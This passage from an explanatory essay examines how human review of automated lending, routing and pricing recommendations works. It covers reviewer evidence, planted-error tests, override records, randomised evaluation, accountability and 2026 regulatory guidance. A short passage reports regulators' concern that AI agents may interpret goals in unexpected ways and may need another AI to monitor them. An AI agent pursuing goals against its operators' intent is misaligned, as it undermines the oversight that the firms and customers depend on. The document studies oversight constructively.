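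Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a similar experiment with a large Asian microlender. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had a lot of information but no explanation, or an explanation but little information. When they had both, defaults were significantly lower than with the machine alone, and the gap between men and women shrank. Evaluators connected newly noticed facts with others they had overlooked.

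It makes sense that the explanation and the fuller file depend on each other. If the software explains that the bakery's score fell because £15,000 left its account, the officer knows where to look, but she also needs a file that contains the builder's invoice. This may be one reason the two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues disagreed about the value of explanations. However, the two lending experiments share two authors and much of their design, so they may not independently confirm each other. A long file with an explanation also takes more than 72 seconds to read.

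Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, argue for showing reviewers less of the AI's output. They asked 150 loan specialists to approve or refuse simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI output, some saw the AI's risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold. The best threshold, 50%, was the point at which someone who relied only on the AI would switch from refusal to approval. Specialists who saw this yes-or-no signal were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They were about 7% faster than those who saw the score.

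A simpler signal can help because people misread scores. If a loan officer treats a score just on the safe side of the threshold as a warning, she will refuse a loan that she should approve. With a plain "yes", she sees the same signal for that borrower as for much safer ones.

However, the specialists in this test had no useful information beyond what the AI had. The joinery's officer did, and a yes-or-no signal would have made her decision harder, because it would show "refuse" both for a firm with a 20% predicted risk of default and for one with 60%. Her evidence justified lending to the first firm, but the same evidence would still leave the second with a 43% risk, far too high to lend. An officer who makes enquiries therefore needs the score and the threshold, while one who only checks the same file may do better without them.

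### Which cases reach a person

The simplest way to give reviewers more time is to send them fewer cases. In *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (2026), Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega studied a bank in Peru that tried out a credit score based on psychological tests. The bank automatically offered loans to small and medium-sized businesses that scored above a threshold, with the amount tied to the score, and loan officers assessed the rest.

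The researchers compared women and men with scores close to the threshold and found that women below it were less likely to take out loans. Some of these women may have turned down an offer, so the result doesn't prove that officers were biased. But it shows why a bank should compare results on both sides of its escalation threshold, which determines who gets an automatic answer and who has to persuade an officer.

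Many lenders send officers the borderline cases, which makes sense because even modest new evidence can change the right decision near the threshold. But people don't necessarily judge these cases well. Lu and Zhang suggest leaving them to the machine and having people reconsider cases whose features don't form a clear pattern. Sending people the most complicated cases is also risky, since the car-loan underwriters Jansen and colleagues studied fell furthest behind the automated system on those.

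A better rule probably depends on what a person could find out. An officer can ask about the joinery's receipts by phone, but has little to add to a tangled credit history that is already in the file. The hard part is specifying in advance which signs suggest a missing fact, such as a sudden fall in receipts or a new court claim.

Any such rule will miss errors that look ordinary, so a firm should also send reviewers a random sample of the remaining cases. *Second Opinions* gives some evidence that this can be useful. The American online lender LendingClub randomly selects some borrowers for a person to verify. Reviewers charged them higher interest rates than other borrowers with the same credit profile, and the reviewers' changes predicted defaults that the AI's estimate had missed.

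The reviewers seem to have interpreted the same information differently rather than found new facts, which is a small exception to the general pattern in lending. They may also have raised rates out of caution, and a change that predicts default isn't necessarily the most profitable one. Random checks also take time. If a rule sends a reviewer 30 cases a day and a random sample adds 10, she has 12 minutes for each case in an eight-hour day instead of 16.

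### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An officer who sees "approve, £40,000" before she opens the file may look for reasons to agree. If she writes down her own decision before seeing the recommendation, she has to read the file, and the firm can see what she would have decided without the software.

But it takes longer for the officer to make her own assessment before seeing the software's, and it can encourage the habit of splitting the difference, because she then has her own figure to average with the software's. She may also defend her first answer because she has committed to it. The German bankers in the experiment by Yang and colleagues all made their own assessment first, so the experiment can't show whether the order helped.

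A narrower question avoids some of these problems. Before the officer sees the recommendation, she can write down what she learned from the visit or phone call and whether it makes the loan safer or riskier. This keeps her from inventing reasons afterwards, and she doesn't have to repeat the model's work. If there was no visit or call, she can go straight to the recommendation.

### Planting known errors

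A firm can test its reviewers' attention by adding cases with known errors. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A bank might insert an application whose income has an extra zero, and a depot might give a van two deliveries at the same time on opposite sides of the city. Reviewers should know that such tests exist but not which cases are tests.

The tests give quick feedback in work where a real mistake may take years to appear. They also make errors more common, which gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. If 2% of 1,000 real recommendations are wrong, adding 20 planted errors roughly doubles the share of wrong recommendations to 4%.

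Testing reviewers with planted errors could backfire if it makes them too suspicious. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the tests raise the share of these errors that reviewers catch from 60% to 80%, reviewers remove four more. But if they also start to overturn 4% of correct recommendations instead of 3%, they add about ten new errors. The firm therefore has to count needless overrides as well as missed planted errors, and should not reward reviewers only for finding the planted ones.

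A few tests also give only a rough estimate of how often one reviewer catches errors. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%, but 100 tests take about five months at one per working day.

Planted errors have two other limits. They can include only the kinds of mistake that someone has thought of, so a reviewer may become good at spotting extra zeros and still miss a supplier's false invoice. The firm also needs a reliable way to stop any planted case that a reviewer approves, or it may pay out a loan to an invented bakery or send a van to an address that doesn't exist.

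### Workload and skill

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending decisions shared by a person and a system, lists workload, stress and fatigue among the factors that affect reviewers but rarely get enough attention. Zara's records suggest that a heavy workload can make people either more or less likely to depart from the software's recommendations. For each extra price they had to set within a product group, managers of Zara's own shops became 2.6 percentage points more likely to do so, apparently because they fell back on old habits, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. The loan officers studied by Chen and colleagues did worse when they were behind on approvals.

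Capping each reviewer's daily cases is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. At five minutes per case, a reviewer can handle 96 a day, so 400 cases would need just over four people instead of one. About eight of the 400 recommendations are wrong. If the extra time raised the share caught from 60% to 80%, the team would catch 1.6 more errors a day, and catching each one would have to save about two days of a reviewer's pay to cover the additional staff. The extra time may be more valuable for preventing needless overrides. If these fell from 3% to 1%, the firm would avoid about eight a day.

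If that still isn't worth the cost, the firm should review fewer cases properly rather than all of them in 72 seconds each. It must then admit that the software decides the rest. A cap can also fail if managers keep the old targets. An officer whose bonus depends on finishing early will hurry through 96 cases just as she hurried through 400.

Züger and colleagues also warn that reviewers' skills can fade as they rely on automated systems, which makes them worse at supervising those systems. A loan officer who only accepts or rejects finished recommendations gets little practice in reading accounts. New staff may never learn to do it, and the bank will notice this when the software fails or conditions change and someone has to assess loans without it.

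Reviewers can keep up their skills by working through some cases from scratch. If an officer handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day and spends five minutes on each of 20, she has one minute for each of the other 380. Customers could also suffer if her unaided judgement is worse than the software's. The bank can avoid this by showing her the recommendation after she has assessed the case but before she makes the final decision.

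Old loans are safer to practise on than live applications because no customer is waiting. An officer can assess 20 in an afternoon and find out immediately which borrowers repaid. The set should include loans that the model badly misjudged, along with what an officer could have learned at the time by phoning the borrower. It should also include plenty of ordinary loans, so that the officer practises accepting good recommendations.

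## Recording decisions and measuring what they add

A bank's officers can practise on old loans only if the bank recorded what the software recommended and what the original officer knew at the time. The bank needs the same records to find out whether its officers' overrides make money.

### Two completed records

The table shows a record for the joinery's loan and one for the delivery to the building site. The details are invented.

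| Field | Loan to the joinery | Delivery to the building site |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Refuse, 20% default risk | Van 3, fourth stop |
| System version | Credit model 5.2, lending policy of January 2026 | Route optimiser 8.1, cost settings of February 2026 |
| Data shown | Saved copies of accounts, bank statements and credit report | Saved copy of orders, driver rota and travel times |
| Final decision | Approve £60,000 over three years | Move the site to van 5 and the pharmacy to van 2 |
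| Reason | Receipts fell because the largest customer had a fire | Van 3's driver has no site card |
| Evidence | Call to the customer, who confirmed that work restarts in April | Site's access rules and card register |
| Expected effect | Default risk of about 11% | 21 km more driving |
| Person | Loan officer 14 | Dispatcher 3 |
| Time | 3 March 2026, recommended 09:12, decided 11:40 | 3 March 2026, recommended 18:05, decided 18:11 |
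| Later outcome | Six payments on time by 30 September | Both deliveries on time, 23 km more than the first plan's estimate |

The bank needs the model's version number to tell whether a run of overrides came from an officer's poor judgment or from a model it has since replaced. It should save the data as the officer saw them, because a link to the live file would also show information added later. Recording the expected effect before anyone knows the outcome lets the bank check how well the officer judges the size of a change, and prevents anyone from improving the reason afterwards.

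A good reason can be short. Officers at the Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied wrote that one client in a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff and that another had provided proof of settlement. The second note is more useful because it names a document that a colleague can ask for.

The firm also needs records of accepted recommendations, refused loans and changed inputs. An officer can raise the income entered for a borrower until the system recommends approval, then accept that recommendation without recording an override. The Central Bank of Bahrain therefore has banks monitor altered inputs and excluded variables as well as overridden ratings.

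### Why simple comparisons mislead

To measure what overrides add, a haulier needs to compare the cost of overridden trips with the counterfactual outcome, which is what those same trips would have cost under the original plan. Comparing them with accepted trips is misleading because dispatchers mostly change difficult trips, which would have been expensive anyway. If overridden trips cost £500 on average and other trips £420, some or all of the £80 difference could be due to the difficulty of the trips.

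A bank has even less evidence for judging its decision to refuse a loan, because it learns who repays only among the applicants it lends to. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose the software recommends 100 loans and an officer refuses ten of them. As in the joinery example, a good loan earns £8,000 and a default costs £45,000. Her refusals cost the bank £80,000 if all ten applicants would have repaid, and saved it £450,000 if all ten would have defaulted. They saved money overall if at least two would have defaulted, but the bank will never know whether any would have.

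The same gap affects the software. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misstate a credit model's accuracy for all applicants. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls learning only from accepted cases a naive solution. In the joinery case, if the officer lends only to borrowers with a verified explanation and the bank retrains its model on those loans, the new model will estimate the risk for firms like the joinery at 11.1%. It will then recommend lending to similar firms without a verified explanation, whose risk is 30.4%.

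When a dispatcher changes a route, the only figure available for the original route's cost is the software's estimate. Suppose that estimate was £400 and the new route cost £415. If accepted routes usually cost 6% more than estimated, the original would have cost about £424, so the change saved about £9. This correction assumes that the estimates are equally reliable for accepted and changed routes, which is doubtful because dispatchers tend to change routes where they think the estimate is wrong.

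Forecasts are much easier to judge, since customers usually buy about the same amount whichever number the planner entered. The firm can keep both the software's forecast and the planner's and compare each with sales, but running out of stock hides part of the demand. If the software forecasts 100 units, the planner forecasts 140 and the shop has only 110, it sells 110 and the software looks more accurate, even if customers wanted 140. It is better to record when the shelf emptied and estimate the missing sales from the days before than to leave such weeks out. Demand was probably high in those weeks, so leaving them out would be unfair to the planner.

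Since demand is mostly known afterwards, a firm can also replay past weeks under different ordering rules. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this with public retail data in *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* to test individual additions to a planning system. They credit an addition only if it had a chance to take effect, changed the plan that was carried out and improved the result. A limit on how far an order could move from the previous one changed only 15 of 681 plans. A method that planned several periods ahead helped in several tests with long delivery times but cost 7.6% more when capacity was tight. These costs come from a simulation, but the same conditions apply to a human reviewer, who can have improved at most 15 of 681 plans if they changed only 15.

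### Assigning cases at random

A bank can learn something about refused loans by assigning applications to officers at random, so that, for example, a lenient and a strict officer each receive 1,000 similar applications. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the idea behind this, which Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed in 2017: use differences between decision-makers instead of guessing every missing outcome.

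| | Approved | Defaulted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient officer | 900 | 54 | £4,338,000 |
| Strict officer | 700 | 21 | £4,487,000 |

The strict officer earned the bank £149,000 more than the lenient officer. If both rank applicants in the same order, the lenient officer approved everyone the strict officer would have approved plus 200 others. Those 200 loans produced 33 defaults, a rate of 16.5%, slightly above the break-even rate of 15.1%. With so few defaults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 25%, so the bank needs more cases before it tells the lenient officer to change. The comparison also can't show whether applicants refused by every officer would have defaulted.

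Randomly assigning applicants to loan officers does little harm if the officers are interchangeable, but it prevents the bank from sending farm loans to the officer who knows farming. Every applicant still gets a proper decision, although the result may depend on which officer they draw. Once the bank has good evidence that one officer is much worse than the others, it can hardly justify continuing to send her applicants just to collect data.

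A firm can also test review itself by letting randomly chosen cases go through without a reviewer, or test the software by hiding its recommendation on randomly chosen cases. Hiding it on half of each officer's cases can bias the comparison, because officers carry habits from one half to the other. An officer who has learned from the software to look for court claims will look for them on every file, so the comparison will understate the software's benefit. One who has come to depend on the software may do worse without it than someone who never had it, in which case the comparison will overstate the benefit.

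Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 examined how behaviour changes with repeated exposure to an algorithm. They propose giving some people the recommendations throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop at different dates. The firm can then separate the effect on a new user from the effect after months of use, and see how well people manage when they lose the software. The software should log its recommendation even when nobody sees it. This design needs many reviewers, and a bank with 24 loan officers may not have enough.

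The AEA RCT Registry entry *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* describes a trial, due to end on 30 September 2026, that gives an AI assistant to a random group of a bank's loan officers. The researchers planned to record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final action. Their main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans. The two need to be read together because officers who approve only the safest applicants will have few defaults but may earn the bank less. Profit per application, with refusals counted as zero, avoids this problem.

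### Following the recommendation in some disagreements

A firm can measure the effect of overrides more directly by letting reviewers propose them, then following the original recommendation in a random share of cases. The car-parts retailer did something similar when it ignored its buyers' overrides in randomly chosen stores.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how the online fashion retailer Zalando tested its managers' price changes this way. Zalando's software sets discounts, and managers can lower prices further. To limit the risk, the first experiment included only the half of the managers' changes that a forecast rated worse for profit margins. For 15 days, the company blocked these changes for randomly chosen groups of products without telling the managers. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and raised profit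 by 237%. The profit increase is probably measured from a small base, since one half of these products made a loss at the managers' prices.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and included both good and bad changes. Where managers had proposed a change, blocking it raised prices by 14% and cut revenue by 38%, with no clear effect on profit. But profit fell when Zalando blocked the changes that the forecast rated better. It seemed to rise when Zalando blocked the worse ones, though that increase could have been due to chance. If Zalando had run only the first experiment, it might have abolished overrides that were increasing its profit. Each experiment lasted about two weeks, too short to show what happened to unsold clothes at the end of the season.

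This method assumes that one case doesn't affect another. Huelden and colleagues randomised groups of similar products because a customer who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy another pair. At a depot, moving one stop affects other vans, so the dispatcher should randomise whole daily plans. Reviewers also must not know in advance which overrides the firm will ignore. The firm can tell them a test is running, though some may then propose different changes.

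When a test ignores some overrides, the firm loses whatever they would have saved. The firm should exclude any override that concerns safety, the law, fraud or serious harm to a customer. It can't, for example, send a driver without a site card as part of the test. In lending, a random draw could lead a bank to lend to someone the officer believes can't repay, or to refuse a sound business. The bank could restrict the test to small differences in amount, such as £38,000 or £40,000, where both are affordable and within policy, but the results would then apply only to such cases.

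### A test with 800 overrides

Suppose a haulier's dispatchers review AI recommendations for 10,000 trips in a year and propose overriding 800 of them, all safe to test. The firm carries out 700 of the overrides, and those trips cost an average of £500. For the other 100, chosen at random, it follows the AI's recommendation, and the trips cost an average of £540.

saving per override = 540 − 500 = £40

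total saving = 700 × 40 = £28,000

Reviewing 10,000 trips for two minutes each takes about 333 hours, which costs £12,000 at £36 an hour. This includes the time spent on trips that nobody changed. Review seems to leave the firm £16,000 better off. The test cost about £4,000, because the firm gave up a £40 saving on each of 100 trips.

But costs vary a lot from trip to trip. If their standard deviation is £200 in both groups, then

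standard error = 200 × √(1/700 + 1/100) = £21.4

95% interval = 40 ± 1.96 × 21.4, or about −£2 to £82 per override

The overrides may save nothing, or twice the estimated amount. They have to save at least £17 each (£12,000 ÷ 700) to cover the cost of review, and the test is too small to show whether they do.

The firm could follow the recommendation in half of the 800 cases. If the average saving stayed at £40, the interval would narrow to between £12 and £68, but the firm would give up about £16,000 in savings. Keeping the original split for four years would give an interval of £19 to £61, with its lower end just above the £17 needed.

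An easier way to narrow the interval is to subtract the software's predicted cost for the recommended plan from each trip's actual cost, which removes much of the cost difference between long and short trips. If this halves the standard deviation to £100, the original 800 cases also give an interval of £19 to £61. Huelden and colleagues reduced random variation in a similar way, by comparing products' results with those from before the experiment.

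### Estimating the missing outcome

When a firm can't run an experiment, it can use a model to estimate what would have happened. Lenders, for example, use the records of accepted applicants to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, a method called reject inference. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption this method requires in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

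A common version of the method requires that the recorded facts include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and that some applicants with the same recorded facts received loans while others did not. An officer with private information breaks the first condition. The more useful that information is, the less the bank can trust a comparison between the applicants she approved and similar-looking ones she refused. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that some questions can then be answered only with a range, however much data the bank collects.

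Model-based estimates can also change sign when an assumption changes. In December 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that their Chinese lender would have earned CNY 13,377 per loan by following the AI, CNY 223 more than its officers earned. In their May 2026 version, they assumed a different interest rate for loans the AI had recommended refusing, and estimated that the officers earned CNY 1,044 more than the lender would have by following the AI.

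In a discussion of the study by Chen and colleagues, Liu objected most to the assumption that a borrower who defaulted under the officer's terms would also have defaulted under the AI's. If an officer doubles a loan and the larger debt ruins the borrower, the calculation counts the smaller loan as a default too, which hides much of the damage the officer did. Liu suggested estimating the default risk separately for each set of terms. He also asked for a count of loans that the AI approved and officers refused. He considered the gap in the data a small concern if these loans were under 5%, but a reason for stronger caveats if they were 20–30%.

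Making these estimates takes little more than an analyst's time and doesn't change the decision any customer gets. But it requires the bank to keep data on people it refused, which privacy law may forbid. A wrong estimate can also harm future applicants if the bank uses it to remove a review that would have protected them. Anyone presenting an estimate should show how it changes under two or three other reasonable assumptions.

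### Turning reasons into inputs and rules

Once the haulier has recorded reasons for its 800 overrides, it can sort them by what would make each one unnecessary.

| Reason | Overrides | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading takes longer than planned | 280 | Use each customer's past unloading times as an input |
| Customer is never ready before nine | 190 | Add a time window as a rule |
| Roadworks will cause delays | 130 | Enter a slower travel time with an end date |
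| Driver prefers another area | 110 | Compare the cost with and without the preference |
| No clear reason | 90 | Ask the dispatcher, and restrict such changes if they don't help |

The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires banks to analyse whether overrides come from weaknesses in a model. If people override a model often and by large amounts, the bank must recalibrate or replace it. American regulators also count user feedback among the things that improve later versions of a model, in the Federal Reserve's non-binding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

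A bank could turn the joinery officer's reason into a field that asks whether someone has confirmed a temporary cause for a fall in receipts. The choices should be "confirmed", "checked and not confirmed" and "not checked". If the form offers only yes or no, the model will treat a borrower nobody rang the same as one whose story proved false. The bank should run the new version silently beside the old one and compare their recommendations before switching. As with learned routing rules, it also has to make sure the software doesn't treat a habit as a fact.

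When a firm uses overrides to improve its software, the measured value of human review falls. If the haulier adds the unloading times and time windows to its software, up to 470 of its 800 overrides become unnecessary, and the dispatchers seem to contribute less the following year. The firm should count that improvement as part of their contribution when it decides how many dispatchers to keep.

### When to review more or less

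The haulier should expand review where the whole interval for the saving is above the cost, cut it where the whole interval is below, and keep testing otherwise. Zalando's results show that one average for all cases can be a poor guide. The company could keep the managers' better-rated price changes and block the rest. A lender can compare how well its ratings predict defaults before and after overrides. The Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* reproduces this check from the European guidelines.

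Results for individual reviewers need more caution. European capital rules, quoted by the banking regulator EBA, require certain banks to analyse overrides by person as well as in total. But if a dispatcher proposes 30 overrides and the firm follows the AI's recommendation anyway in ten of them, the margin of error on his average saving is about £150 either way, which is far too wide to justify a bonus or a warning.

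Human review can account for much of the cost of an automated process. In a letter in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the software company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The executive also accepts that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely step in.

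Rare disasters are another reason to be careful about cutting review. If 10,000 unreviewed trips produce no serious accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If each accident costs £100,000, that is an expected loss of up to £30 per trip, while two minutes of a dispatcher's time costs £1.20. Before cutting review, the firm needs to find out whether a dispatcher could spot the danger in two minutes, and planted errors can help with that.

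## Who answers for the decision, and what the law requires

A haulier can measure whether its dispatchers' overrides save money and cut back review where they don't, but it must still decide who answers for a trip that ends badly, whether or not anyone reviewed it. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan, the customer blames the loan officer who signed the letter. The only person who can explain the score may be an engineer at the company that built the scoring model. The head of credit policy, whom the customer will never hear of, chose the score above which the bank refuses loans. She could have changed the result for this customer and hundreds of others.

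The person blamed for a decision may not be the one who can explain it or the one who can change it. If a bank assumes that the officer who clicked "refuse" controlled the decision, it may punish her without changing the threshold behind the AI's recommendation.

### When a reviewer can fairly answer

A reviewer can fairly answer for a final decision if she had the authority, time, information and competence to make a different one.

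| Condition | What to ask | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Could she change the recommendation without risking her job or bonus? | Overrides need a manager's signature, but acceptances don't |
| Time | Could she read the documents that mattered? | She has 400 cases in eight hours |
| Information | Could she see the fact that made the recommendation wrong, or find it out? | The screen shows a score but not the debt behind it |
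| Competence | Had she learned to recognise this kind of problem? | She has never had to read a set of accounts |

Time is the easiest condition to check. A manager who assigns an officer 400 cases a day has in effect decided that she won't read most of them properly, and he should answer for that choice.

The conditions can be met to different degrees. An officer with 72 seconds to decide can still be held responsible for missing an extra zero in the income figure on the first screen, but hardly for missing a forged invoice on page 30. She takes on more of the responsibility when she overrides the software, because she is relying on a fact that only she brought to the decision.

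A firm can easily distort accountability by investigating only the overrides that go wrong. If a loan officer has to explain every default on a loan she approved against the software's advice, but none on the loans it recommended, following its advice is safer for her, and she will soon accept recommendations she has good reason to reject.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the system and its makers at that person's expense. This moral crumple zone forms when someone is held responsible for a result they had little control over.

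Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out of the reactor system. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

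Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. Designers had built a control room that gave the operators false information. A presidential commission recognised these problems and recommended better control rooms, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

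A loan officer who sees a score but not the mistaken debt behind it is in much the same position as those operators. If the bank later calls the refusal "the officer's decision", that is accurate but leaves out everyone who decided what she would see.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber in 2019. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case only partly fits the theory, because federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly.

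Case histories of famous accidents can't show how often reviewers take unfair blame. In lending, the bank rather than the officer usually compensates the customer. But a reviewer can lose a bonus or a job without anyone outside the firm hearing about it.

### Rules that require a human

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that legally requiring a person to review each recommendation can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies can legitimise faulty algorithms.

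Suppose a public agency wants to use a risk score that critics consider unreliable. The agency replies that an official will always make the final decision. This reply greatly weakens the objection, although nobody has shown that the official can spot a wrong score. If a wrong score later harms someone, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official.

Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to support any proposed human oversight with evidence. The agency could then go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved its case through a democratic process. A private bank has no such process, but its board could require the same evidence before a launch, such as results from a trial with planted errors.

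Green's argument is strongest against untested reviews. Evidence from lending is more mixed than its conclusion suggests. Evaluators at an Asian microlender improved on the machine's decisions when they had both an explanation and a full file, while the German bankers who saw only the AI's inputs did not. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule that only requires a person to be present.

There are still good reasons to name a decision-maker. A customer with new information needs to reach someone who can act on it, and a regulator needs someone to question. If no one is named, the vendor can blame the bank's data, the bank can blame the vendor's model, and the customer's problem goes unresolved. People may also take more care when they are held responsible for the results. The Chinese loan officers seemed to make better use of what they knew once defaults counted in their evaluations.

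These points don't require the named person to be the one at the screen. Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, financial firms must assign responsibility for each main area to a senior manager. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the Financial Conduct Authority can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A bank could name two people for each lending process. The lending officer would answer for what she checked and decided, and a senior manager would answer for the thresholds, the workload, the screen and the choice of vendor. This would keep a named decision-maker without making her take the blame for failures she didn't control.

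### Regulators' doubts in 2026

Financial regulators have also begun to question human review as a control. Alexander (2026) reported in May, in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered retaining overall accountability more important than human review.

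The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes meetings in late 2025 where banks and insurers discussed how AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants suggested putting more effort into testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. As regulated firms, they have an interest in cheaper controls.

In June, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a conference of central bankers that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", and that firms might need more sophisticated governance (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She was talking about software that trades or makes payments by itself, so her doubt applies less to a loan officer who decides one application at a time.

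The Financial Stability Board's consultation report of the same month listed the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among the misconceptions that can weaken oversight, a point that applies to both. It added that agents are difficult to oversee in practice because an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them. In some cases a firm may need another AI to monitor the agent.

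One of the report's case studies shows why there is pressure to cut review. A large insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. Staff used to take one to three days to answer. Software now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews the draft. Assuming each review takes ten minutes, the team spends about 667 hours a month on reviews. Review is then by far the slowest step, so someone will propose removing it.

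The Financial Stability Board published its final guidance on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the guidance says more intensive human oversight is critical for higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that, under the guidance, the amount of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. The final version drops the draft's advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warns that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

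The officials still want human review but would let firms choose where it happens. Under such a policy, a bank might let an agent request missing documents on its own but require human approval before it changes a borrower's interest rate.

### Model risk guidance for American banks

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions that rely on a model. The new letter, SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7, issued in 2011, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. One of the other two regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

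The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge, which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Effective challenge covers a model's whole life, from design to monitoring. A loan officer who overrides a score does something much narrower. She may help one borrower, but the model will repeat the mistake unless someone with more influence takes up the problem.

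The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that do not rest on such theories. At an American bank, the 4% estimate for a bakery would come from a model, but a fixed cap on unsecured loans probably would not count as one. The cap made the difference between £60,000 and £40,000 for the bakery, so a bank that checks only its models could miss the part of the process that matters most to the customer.

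The regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a conventional default model but not a language model that drafts the credit memo. Each bank's own risk management has to choose controls for the excluded tools, even though their errors are the hardest to spot. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these tools.

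The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret. The bank is still responsible when it uses a vendor's model, and it should understand in outline how the model works, test its results and keep monitoring them.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American law is much stricter about what a bank tells the applicant. Under Regulation B, the binding rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Writing that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards isn't enough. Businesses with revenue of up to $1 million get similar protection, while larger ones have to request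 the reasons in writing.

The official commentary on the regulation explains which reasons to give when software and a person both take part in a decision. Suppose a lender approves applications with a default risk below 2%, refuses those above 10% and sends the rest to an officer.

| How the refusal happened | Where the stated reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score was above 10% and the lender refused automatically | Factors in the score |
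| The score was low enough for approval, but an officer then refused | Factors the officer reviewed |
| The score fell in between, and an officer refused | Both |

So an officer who refuses a borderline case because the owner's explanation did not hold up can't let the software list "high debt" as the only reason. She needs to record her real reason when she decides, which is hard if she has only seconds per case.

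The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can list "length of employment" without stating how long would have been enough. A notice can also correctly list the factors the lender used when the lender had the facts wrong, as when an unpaid debt belongs to somebody else. The notice is still useful then, because the applicant learns what to dispute.

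### Automated credit decisions in the EU

In the European Union, by contrast, the rules depend first on whether a person took part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a lender relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

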